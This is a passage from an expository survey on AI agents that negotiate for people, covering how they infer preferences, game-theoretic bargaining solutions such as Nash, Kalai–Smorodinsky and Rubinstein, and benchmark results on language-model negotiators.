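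Distinguishing a preference from a habit matters less when the agent is dealing with a counterparty. It is often enough to predict which offers he will accept, and a habit predicts that as well as a preference does. The distinction matters more when the agent acts for someone. An agent that booked for the traveller and mistook her habit for a preference would keep buying her slow tickets. Imitating human text may help an agent tell the two apart, because people write constantly about each other's conduct and often separate what somebody wanted from what she did by mistake. A language model trained on this text has probably absorbed many of the assumptions that people share, but it will have absorbed their disagreements too. Armstrong and Mindermann list evidence that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person when the order of the questions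 changes.

### What a question is worth

The traveller could also just tell the agent that she prefers fast trains. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a type of game, now called an assistance game, that gives a person good reason to do this. The person and a machine both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. Both know the initial probability of each possible set of preferences. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine by learning, so the designer need not reward either activity separately.

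When a person is teaching an agent what she wants, her actions mean something different from usual. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the agent should learn from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if her preferences were different. Suppose there are three trains, the faster ones cost more, and a traveller who moderately values speed would normally take the middle one. If she knows that an agent is learning from her choice, she may take the fastest to show that speed matters to her. An agent that mistakes this for an ordinary choice will conclude that she would pay almost anything to save time.

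The assumption of shared payoffs fits an agent and its principal much better than an agent and its counterparty. A buyer who would pay $100 for the bicycle gains nothing by revealing this to the seller's agent. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) points out that even people who share one agent can have reasons to mislead it, because each may want it to give more weight to their own interests. The paper studies how far people are discouraged from doing this when they would have to make a bad choice to create a false impression.

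Questions take up people's time, so an agent needs some way to decide when to stop asking. Decision theory puts the value of a question at the expected improvement in the decision that follows:

value of *q* = Σ *p*(*y*) · *V*(belief after answer *y*) − *V*(belief now)

The sum runs over the possible answers, *p*(*y*) is the probability of each, and *V* is the expected utility of the best action given a belief. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for language model agents. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking.

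In the train example, suppose the right ticket is worth 2 units to the traveller and the wrong one is worth nothing. The agent can ask her which she prefers, but asking subtracts 0.1 units.

| Cheap trips seen | Belief that she cares about price | Expected utility of booking now | Value of a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

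The agent should ask if it has seen one trip or none, and book without asking if it has seen two. If both tickets were worth ten times as much, the answer would be worth 0.36 even after two trips, and the agent should ask. A question is worth nothing if its answer could not change the booking, however much it would reveal about her. An agent could use the same rule when it interviews its own principal before a negotiation.

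Dong and colleagues tried the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and choosing flights. The language model itself estimated the probabilities of what the user might want and how the user might answer. The rule matched or beat the best of the hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In one set of guessing games with Gemini, an agent following the rule scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that never asked questions scored zero. With accurate probabilities, the rule should not do worse on average than never asking, because the agent asks only when it expects a question to improve its score. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

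### Reading words and offers together

In a negotiation, people reveal their preferences through their offers and what they say about them. Programs have long estimated preferences from offers. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applied Bayesian updating to language, using each of a user's requests to refine an estimate of which flights the user likes. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence.

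The setting is a simulated negotiation about building a sports facility. Six parties, all played by GPT-4.1, have to settle five issues: where to build, how much ecological damage to accept, who gets the jobs, how much federal money to use and what to pay neighbouring cities. Each party has a private score for every option and a private minimum. The company behind the project and the Department of Tourism, which would fund it, each have a veto. Of the 720 possible deals, only 21 satisfy five or more parties including both veto holders, and only three satisfy everyone. The parties exchange proposals and remarks for up to 24 rounds, and the company makes the last proposal, which decides the outcome.

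The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about each other party. A hypothesis consists of a ranking of the five issues by importance and a simple pattern of likes and dislikes within each issue. Two kinds of evidence then change the probabilities:

- **Offers.** The method assumes that a party begins with high demands and lowers them over time. A hypothesis gains probability if the party's latest proposal would, under that hypothesis, give it about the utility one would expect it to demand at that stage.
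- **Words.** The language model reads the conversation and reduces it to simple signals, each with a target (an issue, an option or a comparison between two of them) and a stance for or against. The probability that a party speaks up for an issue is that issue's share of everything the party cares about.

The agent multiplies the two probabilities and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose two hypotheses about the labour union are equally likely. Job rules make up half of the union's concerns under the first hypothesis and a fifth under the second. The union says that jobs are important to its members, which favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 2.5. Its offer also favours the first, say by a factor of 1.2. The combined odds are 3 to 1, so the first hypothesis now has a probability of 0.75.

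Konishi and colleagues compared the method with agents that made no explicit estimates of the other parties' preferences, with Bayesian estimates based on offers alone, and with estimates that the language model guessed. They ran each version 500 times. In some versions only the company made estimates, and in others every party did.

| Method | Who estimates | Final deal satisfies all six | Final deal satisfies at least five, including both vetoes |
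|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | Nobody | 37% | 76% |
| Language model's guess | Company | 40% | 75% |
| Offers only | Company | 45% | 82% |
| Offers and words | Company | 46% | 78% |
| Language model's guess | Everyone | 32% | 69% |
| Offers only | Everyone | 56% | 92% |
| Offers and words | Everyone | 62% | 89% |

The combined method produced full agreement most often, but most of its improvement over making no estimates comes from tracking offers. When everyone used the method, analyzing words as well raised full agreement by another six points, though chance could plausibly produce a difference about that large with 500 runs. It also lowered the looser kind of agreement by three points. When only the company estimated preferences, analyzing words made almost no difference to full agreement. An agent that negotiates with strangers is closer to this last case, because it can't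 count on the others to run the same program.

The success rates measure whether the final proposal meets the parties' private minimums, not whether they would have accepted it. Even without explicit estimates, somebody proposed a valid deal at some point in 97 per cent of the runs, but ending on one was harder.

Better estimates did not reliably lead to better outcomes. The language model's direct guesses about the other parties' scores had a mean squared error of 163, close to the combined method's 159 and lower than the 189 for estimates from offers alone. Yet agents that relied on such guesses reached full agreement less often than the Bayesian agents, and the gap was widest when every agent relied on them. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did better because its errors were more even across the parties. Another possibility, reflected in the title of *Counterparty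 Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), is that knowing what others want and bargaining well are partly separate skills.

The method assumes that what the parties say is broadly true. If the union exaggerates its interest in jobs to win a concession on something else, the factor of 2.5 moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Konishi and colleagues suggest trusting a party's words less when its offers contradict them. But a clever bluffer would make offers consistent with its false claims, and an agent would then have to consider what the bluffer wants it to believe. The method also leaves out the parties' reservation values. It can estimate that the union cares most about jobs, but not how bad a deal would have to be before the union walked out.

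### Tests on language models

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) tests how well a language model infers preferences without such machinery. It uses CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues in which two people divide up camping supplies. Each person ranks food, water and firewood by importance, and the model has to work out the other side's ranking. A model with 70 billion parameters, prompted to reason in steps, identified the top priority 63 per cent of the time and the whole ranking 37 per cent of the time, compared with 34 and 17 per cent for random guessing. The scoring gives extra weight to the early part of a conversation, when the speakers have revealed little, so these figures understate the model's accuracy by the end. They still show that the model would often misjudge what to offer in the opening exchanges, when the parties are setting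 their demands.

Unlike a reader of old dialogues, a model in a live conversation can ask what someone wants. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could discover a user's hidden preferences with a limited number of questions. GPT-4o played the user, answering truthfully but volunteering nothing. Success ranged from 32 to 98 per cent, depending on the task, the topic and how much there was to discover. In one example, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai but had not mentioned avoiding spicy food. GPT-4o-mini found this out with its third question, about dietary restrictions, after asking about cuisine and the style of restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, asked about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question, after questions about regional cooking, local dishes and festivals. Each of its questions followed naturally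 from the previous answer, but a model that calculated the value of each answer would probably have asked about dietary restrictions first. All four models tested were small or are now old, and simulated users are likely to be more consistent than real ones.

Preferences also depend on circumstances, as the café owner's did. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether a model can tell from earlier conversations which preference applies in which context. One of its imaginary users wants complex procedures broken into tiny numbered steps, with a check after each major section. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests whether models carry a user's working standards over to a new task weeks later. Giving three models the relevant earlier conversation helped them follow the user's standards, but it also made them invent evidence more often. Condensing the conversation into a short note gave no reliable advantage. The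 test drew on just two users, so it can't show how common the problem is. Invented evidence would be serious in a negotiation, because an agent that remembers what a supplier cared about last year might also invent terms that the supplier never offered.

Training can improve a model's ability to infer what people want. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Gemma-2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on a task without conversation. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and learns which one the user chose. Its recommendations were judged against those of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Before special training, the model agreed with the program about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Agreement rose to 69 per cent with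 training on the users' actual choices and to 84 per cent with training on the program's recommendations.

The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong, because one or two rounds are not enough to know what the user wants. They may still teach a model more than the user's actual choices do, since they reflect the evidence available at each point, while an actual choice can depend on something not yet revealed. The comparison favours training on recommendations, because the score measures agreement with the program. But the models also differed in how they erred. When the model trained on recommendations gave a wrong answer, it assigned an average probability of 52 per cent to the program's second choice and 17 per cent to its last. For the model trained on actual choices, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent. Both models learned by imitation, one from users' choices and the other from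 a calculation about them. The simulated users in the main test always chose the flight that was best for them, so the test does not show how either model would handle a traveller who books the first flight listed.

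## Judging whether a proposed deal is good

An agent that knows what the other side wants must still decide whether an offer is worth taking. To do so, it must compare the offer with what its principal gets if the talks fail and with better deals that might still be available.

### Limits and the range between them

A party's reservation value is the lowest utility at which it prefers a deal to no deal. In a sale, people usually express it as a price, such as the bicycle seller's $80 and the buyer's $100. Negotiators call the range between these two prices the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer would pay at most $75, the zone would be empty and the seller's agent should end the talks.

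The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they reach no deal. A party's reservation value normally equals its own utility in that pair, because it has no reason to accept less than it gets by refusing. The two can differ when a principal sets its agent's limit. A manager might tell a purchasing agent to pay no more than $95 for a part, although the company would rather pay $100 than go without.

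### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are negotiating over a price and a delivery date. Winning on price is worth 7 points to Ana and winning on the date is worth 3, while for Ben the values are reversed. They can split either issue, and half an issue is worth half its points. If they reach no deal, each gets 4 points.

Splitting both issues down the middle is the obvious compromise, but it is not Pareto-efficient. It gives Ana and Ben 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 each, a gain of 1 over having no deal. If Ana instead wins the price outright and Ben wins the date, each gets 7, a gain of 3.

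The trade is also the Nash bargaining solution, because it gives the largest product of gains:

(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ) × (*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ)

Here *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one, with subscripts for Ana and Ben. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the trade and 1 for the even split. If Ana also took a third of the date, she would get 8 and Ben 4.67, and the product would fall to 2.67.

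Now suppose another supplier makes Ana an offer, so that walking away is worth 6 to her and still worth 4 to Ben. The even split now leaves Ana worse off than walking away, even if it looks fair. The trade still benefits both, but the Nash solution gives Ana slightly more than the trade does. If she wins the price and a share *s* of the date, her gain over walking away is 1 + 3*s* and Ben's is 3 − 7*s*. The product of these gains is largest at *s* = 1/21, where the deal is worth about 7.14 to Ana and 6.67 to Ben.

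| Deal | Ana gets | Ben gets | Product if no deal gives 4 and 4 | Product if no deal gives 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 5 | 5 | 1 | Ana should refuse |
| Trade the issues | 7 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Trade, and Ana gets 1/21 of the date | 7.14 | 6.67 | 8.38 | 3.05 |

Ana's stronger position moves the solution only a little, because Ben loses 2.33 points for each extra point she gains from the date.

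The calculation requires both parties' utilities. If Ana's agent assumed that Ben shared Ana's priorities, it would conclude that their utilities add up to 10 however the two issues are divided. Since each party gets 4 without a deal, the even split would then look like the Nash solution, and the agent would settle for a gain of 1 when 3 was available.

### Nash's four conditions

The mathematician John Nash did not start from the product. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash started from general assumptions about what a solution should be like, and only one formula satisfies all four of the conditions he arrived at:

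- The solution is Pareto-efficient.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change which deal is the solution.
- If some deals become unavailable but the solution is not among them, it remains the solution. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The case in which Ana gets 6 without a deal shows how the conditions lead to the product. The condition about units allows multiplying Ana's gains by 7/8 and Ben's by 3/8. The rescaled gains from any available deal then add up to at most 2. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, their positions would be interchangeable, and an efficient solution would give each a rescaled gain of 1. In the original units, this is a deal worth 7.14 to Ana and 6.67 to Ben, which they can make. Their real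 options are a smaller set that contains this deal, so it is their solution too, by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The condition critics dispute is independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), a philosophical paper on what bargaining theory can contribute to principles of justice, argues against it. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with a condition called monotonicity. Suppose new deals become available, so that for any amount Ana gets, Ben can get at least as much as before. If the most Ana could get hasn't changed, monotonicity requires that Ben not end up worse off.

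The resulting solution gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. If each would get 4 without a deal, the solution is again the trade. If Ana would instead get 6 without a deal, she could gain at most 2.29 and Ben at most 3.43. The solution gives each of them 61 per cent of their maximum gain, for totals of 7.39 for Ana and 6.09 for Ben.

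The earlier case where no deal gives 4 to each illustrates the dispute. If a regulator fixes the price at the level Ana wants, only the date is still open. Ben loses every deal in which he won part of the price issue, but he wasn't going to get any of those. The Nash solution stays at 7 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 7.30 for Ana and 6.31 for Ben, because the best Ben could hope for has fallen from 8.29 to 7. It seems odd that he should get less because he lost options that neither party would have chosen.

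The Nash solution has an awkward case of its own, in which a party gains less even though its options have improved. Suppose two parties can each gain 3, or either can gain 4 while the other gains nothing, and they can also agree on mixtures of these deals. The Nash solution is 3 each. Then a new deal becomes available that gives the first party 4 and the second 2.8. All the earlier deals are still available, and for almost any gain the first party might get, the second can now get more. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new deal, which cuts the second party's gain from 3 to 2.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both gains from 3 to 3.08.

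An agent acting for Ana alone would want more for her than either solution gives, so it would use them to estimate what Ben might regard as reasonable. The choice between them matters little for that purpose. Ana's results under the two solutions differ by 0.25 if she gets 6 without a deal, whereas misjudging Ben's priorities left her 2 worse off in the first version of the example.

### When to accept and when to wait

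An offer above the reservation value can still be worth refusing if a better one is likely to follow. The agent should accept when the offer is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing:

*u*(offer) ≥ (1 − *q*) · *V* + *q* · *d*

Here *q* is the probability that refusing ends the talks, *V* is what the agent expects to get if the talks continue, and *d* is what it gets with no deal. Suppose Ben offers Ana the even split, worth 5 to her, and no deal is worth 4. She expects him to agree to the trade, worth 7, if the talks continue. She should refuse if the risk of a breakdown is below two thirds. If his offer were worth 6.5, she should refuse only if the risk were below one sixth.

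*V* depends on what the agent will do later, so when there are several rounds, the agent has to work backwards from the last one. Suppose Ben will make up to three offers, each equally likely to be worth 5, 6 or 7 to Ana. Each time she refuses, there is a 10 per cent risk that he leaves, and she gets 4 if they make no deal. She should therefore accept any third offer, which will be worth 6 on average. This means that refusing the second offer is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8.

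| Offer | Expected value of refusing | Ana should accept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.04 | 7 |
| Second | 5.80 | 6 or 7 |
| Third | 4.00 | 5, 6 or 7 |

With a 30 per cent risk, refusing the first offer is worth only 5.49, so Ana should take a 6 immediately. The example assumes that Ben's offers do not depend on Ana's, which is rarely true when the parties take turns making offers. Still, it shows that accepting the first proposal that beats no deal, as the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* tended to do, is right only if later offers are unlikely to be better or refusing is very risky.

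### Why the deal rate says little about skill

A negotiating agent's average gain is its deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, multiplied by its average gain per deal. The simplest way to score an agent is by its deal rate alone, but an agent can raise that rate by accepting less per deal. Suppose the bicycle seller meets many buyers whose limits are spread evenly between $80 and $100, and offers each of them one final price. At $81, she sells to 95 per cent of them and gains an average of 95 cents per buyer. At $90, she sells to only half of them but gains an average of $5 per buyer. A high deal rate is also a bad sign if some of the negotiations have no zone of possible agreement.

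Lei (2026) found this pattern in *PrefBench*, where language models sold packages of optional extras for a Mercedes saloon to simulated buyers. The seller sees the package's list price, its cost (set at half the list price) and a rough profile of the buyer, such as age and income band, but not how much the buyer would pay or how patient the buyer is. It has up to five rounds to agree on a price. Each seller, including two simple programs, went through the same 7,500 negotiations. One program makes random offers, and the other opens at about 2.2 times the list price and comes down in equal steps to 1.1 times.

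| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit per negotiation | Average profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| Falling price | 73% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

The language models nearly always sold in the first round. Their step-by-step reasoning was switched off in these runs, but even with it on, DeepSeek V4 Pro earned only $5,232 on average in a smaller test of 100 negotiations. A prompt that explained the situation in more detail made DeepSeek V4 Flash sell even more often and cut its profit to $4,143.

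The simulated buyers were unusually generous, though. No package lists for more than $18,860, yet buyers who dealt with the falling-price program paid over $25,000 on average. If each option is equally likely to appear in a package, selling everything at list price would earn about $6,850 a deal, almost exactly what DeepSeek V4 Flash earned. The models may have charged what a real dealer would charge. That is a sensible guess from records of human behaviour, but it was wrong in this market, and the models rarely opened with prices high enough to show that buyers would pay more. The buyers also immediately accept any price within their limit, whereas a real buyer might hold out for a better one or try another dealer. Lei wrote the rules for their behaviour rather than estimating them from real negotiations, so the dollar figures measure performance in this simulation, and real profits could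 be quite different.

### Measuring the share of the gain

A fairer measure is how much of the available gain an agent gets. In the bicycle sale there is $20 to divide, and a buyer who pays $88 gets 60 per cent of it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 13 language models that negotiated a single price, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. The other side was a program with a hidden reservation value, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas determined its offers and whether it accepted, and GPT-5.2 only put these decisions into words. Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no zone of possible agreement.

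After each round, the models also reported what they believed about the other side. The table shows seven of the 13 models and a simple program that moves 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. The error in beliefs combines mistakes about the other side's reservation value, urgency and stance, and lower is better.

| Agent | Deals closed when possible | Share of available gain | Error in beliefs |
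|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 39% | none reported |

All the models except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most but took only 52 per cent of the gain, because it compromised quickly. The models were good at recognising when no deal was possible. In 600 such negotiations, Qwen3.6 Plus made one bad agreement and the others made none.

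In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 trading scenarios and missed 29 per cent of the profit it could have made, while the best simple program earned $48,776 and missed half. GPT-4o-mini missed 80 per cent. It walked away from two thirds of the scenarios and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

### Beliefs that do not improve decisions

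Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but a middling share of the gain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs and did slightly better. For every leading model, the error in its beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds of negotiation, although each new offer should have given it more information.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some of the models better information about the other side and compared their results with those of a reference program. The program has the formulas behind the simulated party and works backwards from the last round, much as Ana did. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits, it closed only 1 per cent of the gap between itself and the program. When it received the actual traits, it closed the whole gap and overtook the program, which has only probabilities. This suggests that the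 model can act well on facts about the other side but has trouble deciding under uncertainty, which the rule for accepting or waiting requires. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even with the actual traits.

The wording of messages also affected the models. In some versions, the simulated party's messages reflected its stance, while in otherwise similar versions they gave little away. All 13 models took a smaller share of the gain when the messages were informative, although the extra information should have helped them. The loss was largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, at about 6 percentage points, and for four models it was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models concede too much in response to warm messages and react badly to pressure. People often do the same, so the models may partly be imitating them, although the experiment does not test this.

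The simulated party is much simpler than a person. Its formula for accepting an offer uses the price, its urgency, the time left and how the agent has been conceding, but not the agent's arguments. Neither side can do business elsewhere. The parties negotiate only the price, so they cannot make a trade like Ana and Ben's, and an agent that scores well here could still miss the best deal when there are two issues. When the researchers replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, they got nearly the same ranking of 11 models. That makes the ranking more credible, but the simulated party followed the same formulas in both versions. Without a human score for comparison, it is unclear whether 69 per cent is better than a good human negotiator would manage.

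### Scoring deals by human preference

People care about more than the price, for instance whether they got the product they wanted. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to include this in a score for buyers. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine simulated markets in which one language model buys from another. In the simplest, the two haggle over one product. Others allow deception, give the seller a monopoly or a bad reputation, or let the buyer pay in instalments, and four of the nine offer several products. The score, called MERIT, adds three parts:

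MERIT = 1.01 · (*w* − *p*)/(*w* − *c*) + 0.88 · (*a* − *p*)/(*a* − *c*) + 1.10 · *m*

Here *p* is the price paid, *w* the most the buyer would pay, *c* the seller's cost and *a* the seller's opening price. The last part, *m*, measures how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same. Suppose the seller's cost is $400, the opening price is $550 and the buyer would pay up to $500. Buying the right product for $450 scores 0.51 + 0.59 + 1.10, or about 2.20 out of 3.

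The weights come from a survey of 180 online workers, who read pairs of negotiations and chose the better one in each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting their choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone.

A score that agrees with human judgement can rise even when the principal is no better off. If the seller had opened at $700 and the buyer had still paid $450, the score would rise to about 2.35, although the buyer would have the same product for the same money. People may well rate that deal higher too, because they admire a buyer who bargains a seller down from $700. The score also gives 1.10 points for any purchase of the right product, even at the buyer's limit, so part of it works like a deal rate. The workers were also judging other people's bargains, so the results did not affect them.

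In the main test of newer models, six models bargained as buyers with DeepSeek V3.2 as the seller. For single products, their average score was 1.58 and they closed 96 per cent of deals. Adding MERIT feedback to the prompt raised the average score to 1.75 and barely changed the deal rate. In examples from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ordinary buyer planned to pretend it wasn't interested, while the buyer with MERIT feedback estimated the seller's cost and worked out what a given price would be worth. A fixed schedule of offers, rising from half the buyer's budget to all of it, did badly on average. But Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with the schedule (2.12) than when it chose its own offers (1.87), although it closed only 77 per cent of deals with the schedule.

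The seller in these tests is another language model, and its reactions affect the buyer's score. Oh and colleagues found that when the buyer followed the fixed schedule, talks with a patient seller dragged on without a deal, while an impatient seller broke them off. A buyer's score against DeepSeek V3.2 might therefore change considerably with a different seller. The benchmark does not score sellers.

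Oh and colleagues also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate the buyer's side of negotiations that the workers had preferred, and compared this with putting MERIT feedback in the prompt. For single products, training barely changed the model's score, from 1.325 to 1.332, while the feedback raised it to 1.413. With several products to choose from, training did slightly better, raising the score from 0.986 to 1.459, compared with 1.410 for the feedback. Much of that improvement came from closing more deals, as the trained model's deal rate rose from 65 to 93 per cent.

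## Negotiating over several rounds

Ana's rule for accepting or waiting took Ben's offers as given. When they take turns making offers, what Ana can expect from refusing depends on what Ben would accept next, which depends on what he could expect from refusing her.

### Taking turns

The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the basic version of this problem in 1982. Two parties divide a gain of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can keep taking turns forever. A share that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. A patient party has a δ close to 1. Both parties know both discount factors.

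Let *v*₁ be the share that the first party gets whenever it proposes, and *v*₂ the share that the second party gets whenever it proposes. If the second party refuses an offer, it gets *v*₂ a round later, which is worth δ₂*v*₂ now. The first party therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. The same reasoning holds when the second party proposes:

*v*₁ = 1 − δ₂*v*₂

*v*₂ = 1 − δ₁*v*₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

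*v*₁ = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer's share is 0.53. If the responder's is 0.8 instead, that share rises to 0.71. In the bicycle sale, with $20 to divide, a seller who proposes first would ask for $90.53 in the first case and $94.29 in the second. The impatient buyer accepts $94.29 because waiting to make his own offer would leave him no better off.

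Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which each party's plan is still its best one after any refusal. Without that condition, almost any price could be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the seller announced that she would never take less than $99 and the buyer believed her, he would do best to pay it. But if both have a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer refuses and offers $90, the seller does better to accept than to wait a round for $90.53, so he has no reason to believe her announcement.

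Software agents can exchange offers in seconds, so proposing first gives them almost no advantage. Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.9 per day and the buyer's is 0.8. With one offer a day, the seller gets 0.71 of the surplus if she proposes first and 0.64 if the buyer does. With hundreds of offers a day, she gets about 0.68 whoever starts. Patience still matters, because faster offers don't make an agent's principal any less eager to close. If the two are equally patient, fast offers lead to an even split, which here is also the Nash bargaining solution.

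Some language models do not seem to respond to bargaining power in this way. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times. The study also includes six situations in which one side has a stronger position. According to the paper, people adapted smoothly to the circumstances, while the models settled on fixed points at the extremes of the possible range, whatever their leverage.

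### When an alternative changes nothing

When an offer from another supplier made walking away worth 6 to Ana, the Nash solution raised her result from 7 to about 7.14. In Rubinstein's model, with fast offers and equal patience, the other supplier makes no difference, and she and Ben would still agree on the trade worth 7 to each. Ana can use the other offer only by leaving, which would leave her one point worse off, so Ben can ignore a threat to leave.

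Economists call this the outside-option principle. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving and dealing elsewhere. It has no effect if it is worth less to that party than the deal the two sides would have made without it. If it is worth more, the other side only has to match it. With an alternative worth 7.5, Ana would get 7.5 and Ben 5.83. The Nash formula would give her 7.89 if 7.5 were her disagreement point.

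Which calculation is right depends on how the talks might end. If Ana chooses when to leave, the outside-option principle applies. The Nash calculation is the better guide if neither of them is impatient but each refusal carries a small risk that Ben's employer cancels the project. Ana would then get 6 and Ben only 4, so refusing is less dangerous for her than for him. An agent that mentions every rival offer as leverage, as people often do, may be relying on an offer that does not strengthen its position. Both calculations also assume that Ben knows what the rival offer is worth to Ana, which he may not.

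### When neither side knows the other's limit

In Rubinstein's model, the parties agree on the first offer. Real negotiations take longer, and some fail even though a deal was possible. Economists explain these delays and failures mainly by private information.

Suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum could each be anywhere from $80 to $100, with all amounts equally likely, and each party knows only its own. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure for such a sale meets all of these conditions in equilibrium:

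- They trade whenever the bicycle is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Each party, knowing its own limit, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem holds for any two ranges that overlap, as long as every value in each range is possible and one party's limit carries no information about the other's. In the bicycle case, the buyer would understate his maximum if it affected what he paid. One way to remove that incentive is to charge him the lowest maximum he could have stated and still got the bicycle, which is the seller's minimum. By the same logic, the seller must receive the buyer's maximum. If he would pay up to $92 and she would accept $84, he pays $84, she receives $92, and someone else has to supply the $8 difference. Other procedures that complete every worthwhile sale can set the payments differently, but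 on average they need at least as much outside money.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure that needs no outside money. Each party writes down a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. Honest prices would produce every worthwhile sale, but each party can improve the price by shading its own. Let *v* be the buyer's maximum and *c* the seller's minimum, measured so that $80 is 0 and $100 is 1. One equilibrium has these strategies:

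bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12

asking price = ⅔*c* + 1/4

A buyer who raises his bid slightly makes a few more deals, but he pays half of the increase in every deal he would have made anyway. The two effects balance at the bid given by the formula. The bid reaches the asking price only if ⅔(*v* − *c*) is at least 1/6, so *v* must exceed *c* by at least 1/4, or $5. A buyer with a maximum of $95 bids $91.67, and a seller with a minimum of $92 asks $93, so they don't trade, although a deal would have left them $3 better off in total.

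Only 56 per cent of the worthwhile sales go through, but they produce about 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the lost sales are those with the smallest gains. If *d* is the difference between value and cost, its probability density is 1 − *d* for positive *d*. The possible gains average ∫*d*(1 − *d*)d*d* from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The sales that take place contribute the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case without outside money.

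An honest agent earns less here. A seller with a minimum of $85 should ask $88.33. Against buyers who follow the formula, she then sells half the time and gains $5 per sale on average, or $2.50 per buyer. If she asks for her true minimum, she sells three quarters of the time but gains an average of $2.50 per sale, or $1.88 per buyer. The language models that sold cars in *PrefBench* also closed more deals but earned less.

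### Ten terms and a list of the other side's priorities

A negotiator should benefit from knowing the other side's private information. If Ana knows Ben's priorities, she can offer him just enough that he accepts and keep the rest. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a paper by researchers at Salesforce, tests whether language models do this. Two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Each agent has private weights for the terms. The weights change at random between negotiations, but the buyer always wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. An agent scores 0 for a deal at its walk-away point and 1 for its ideal contract.

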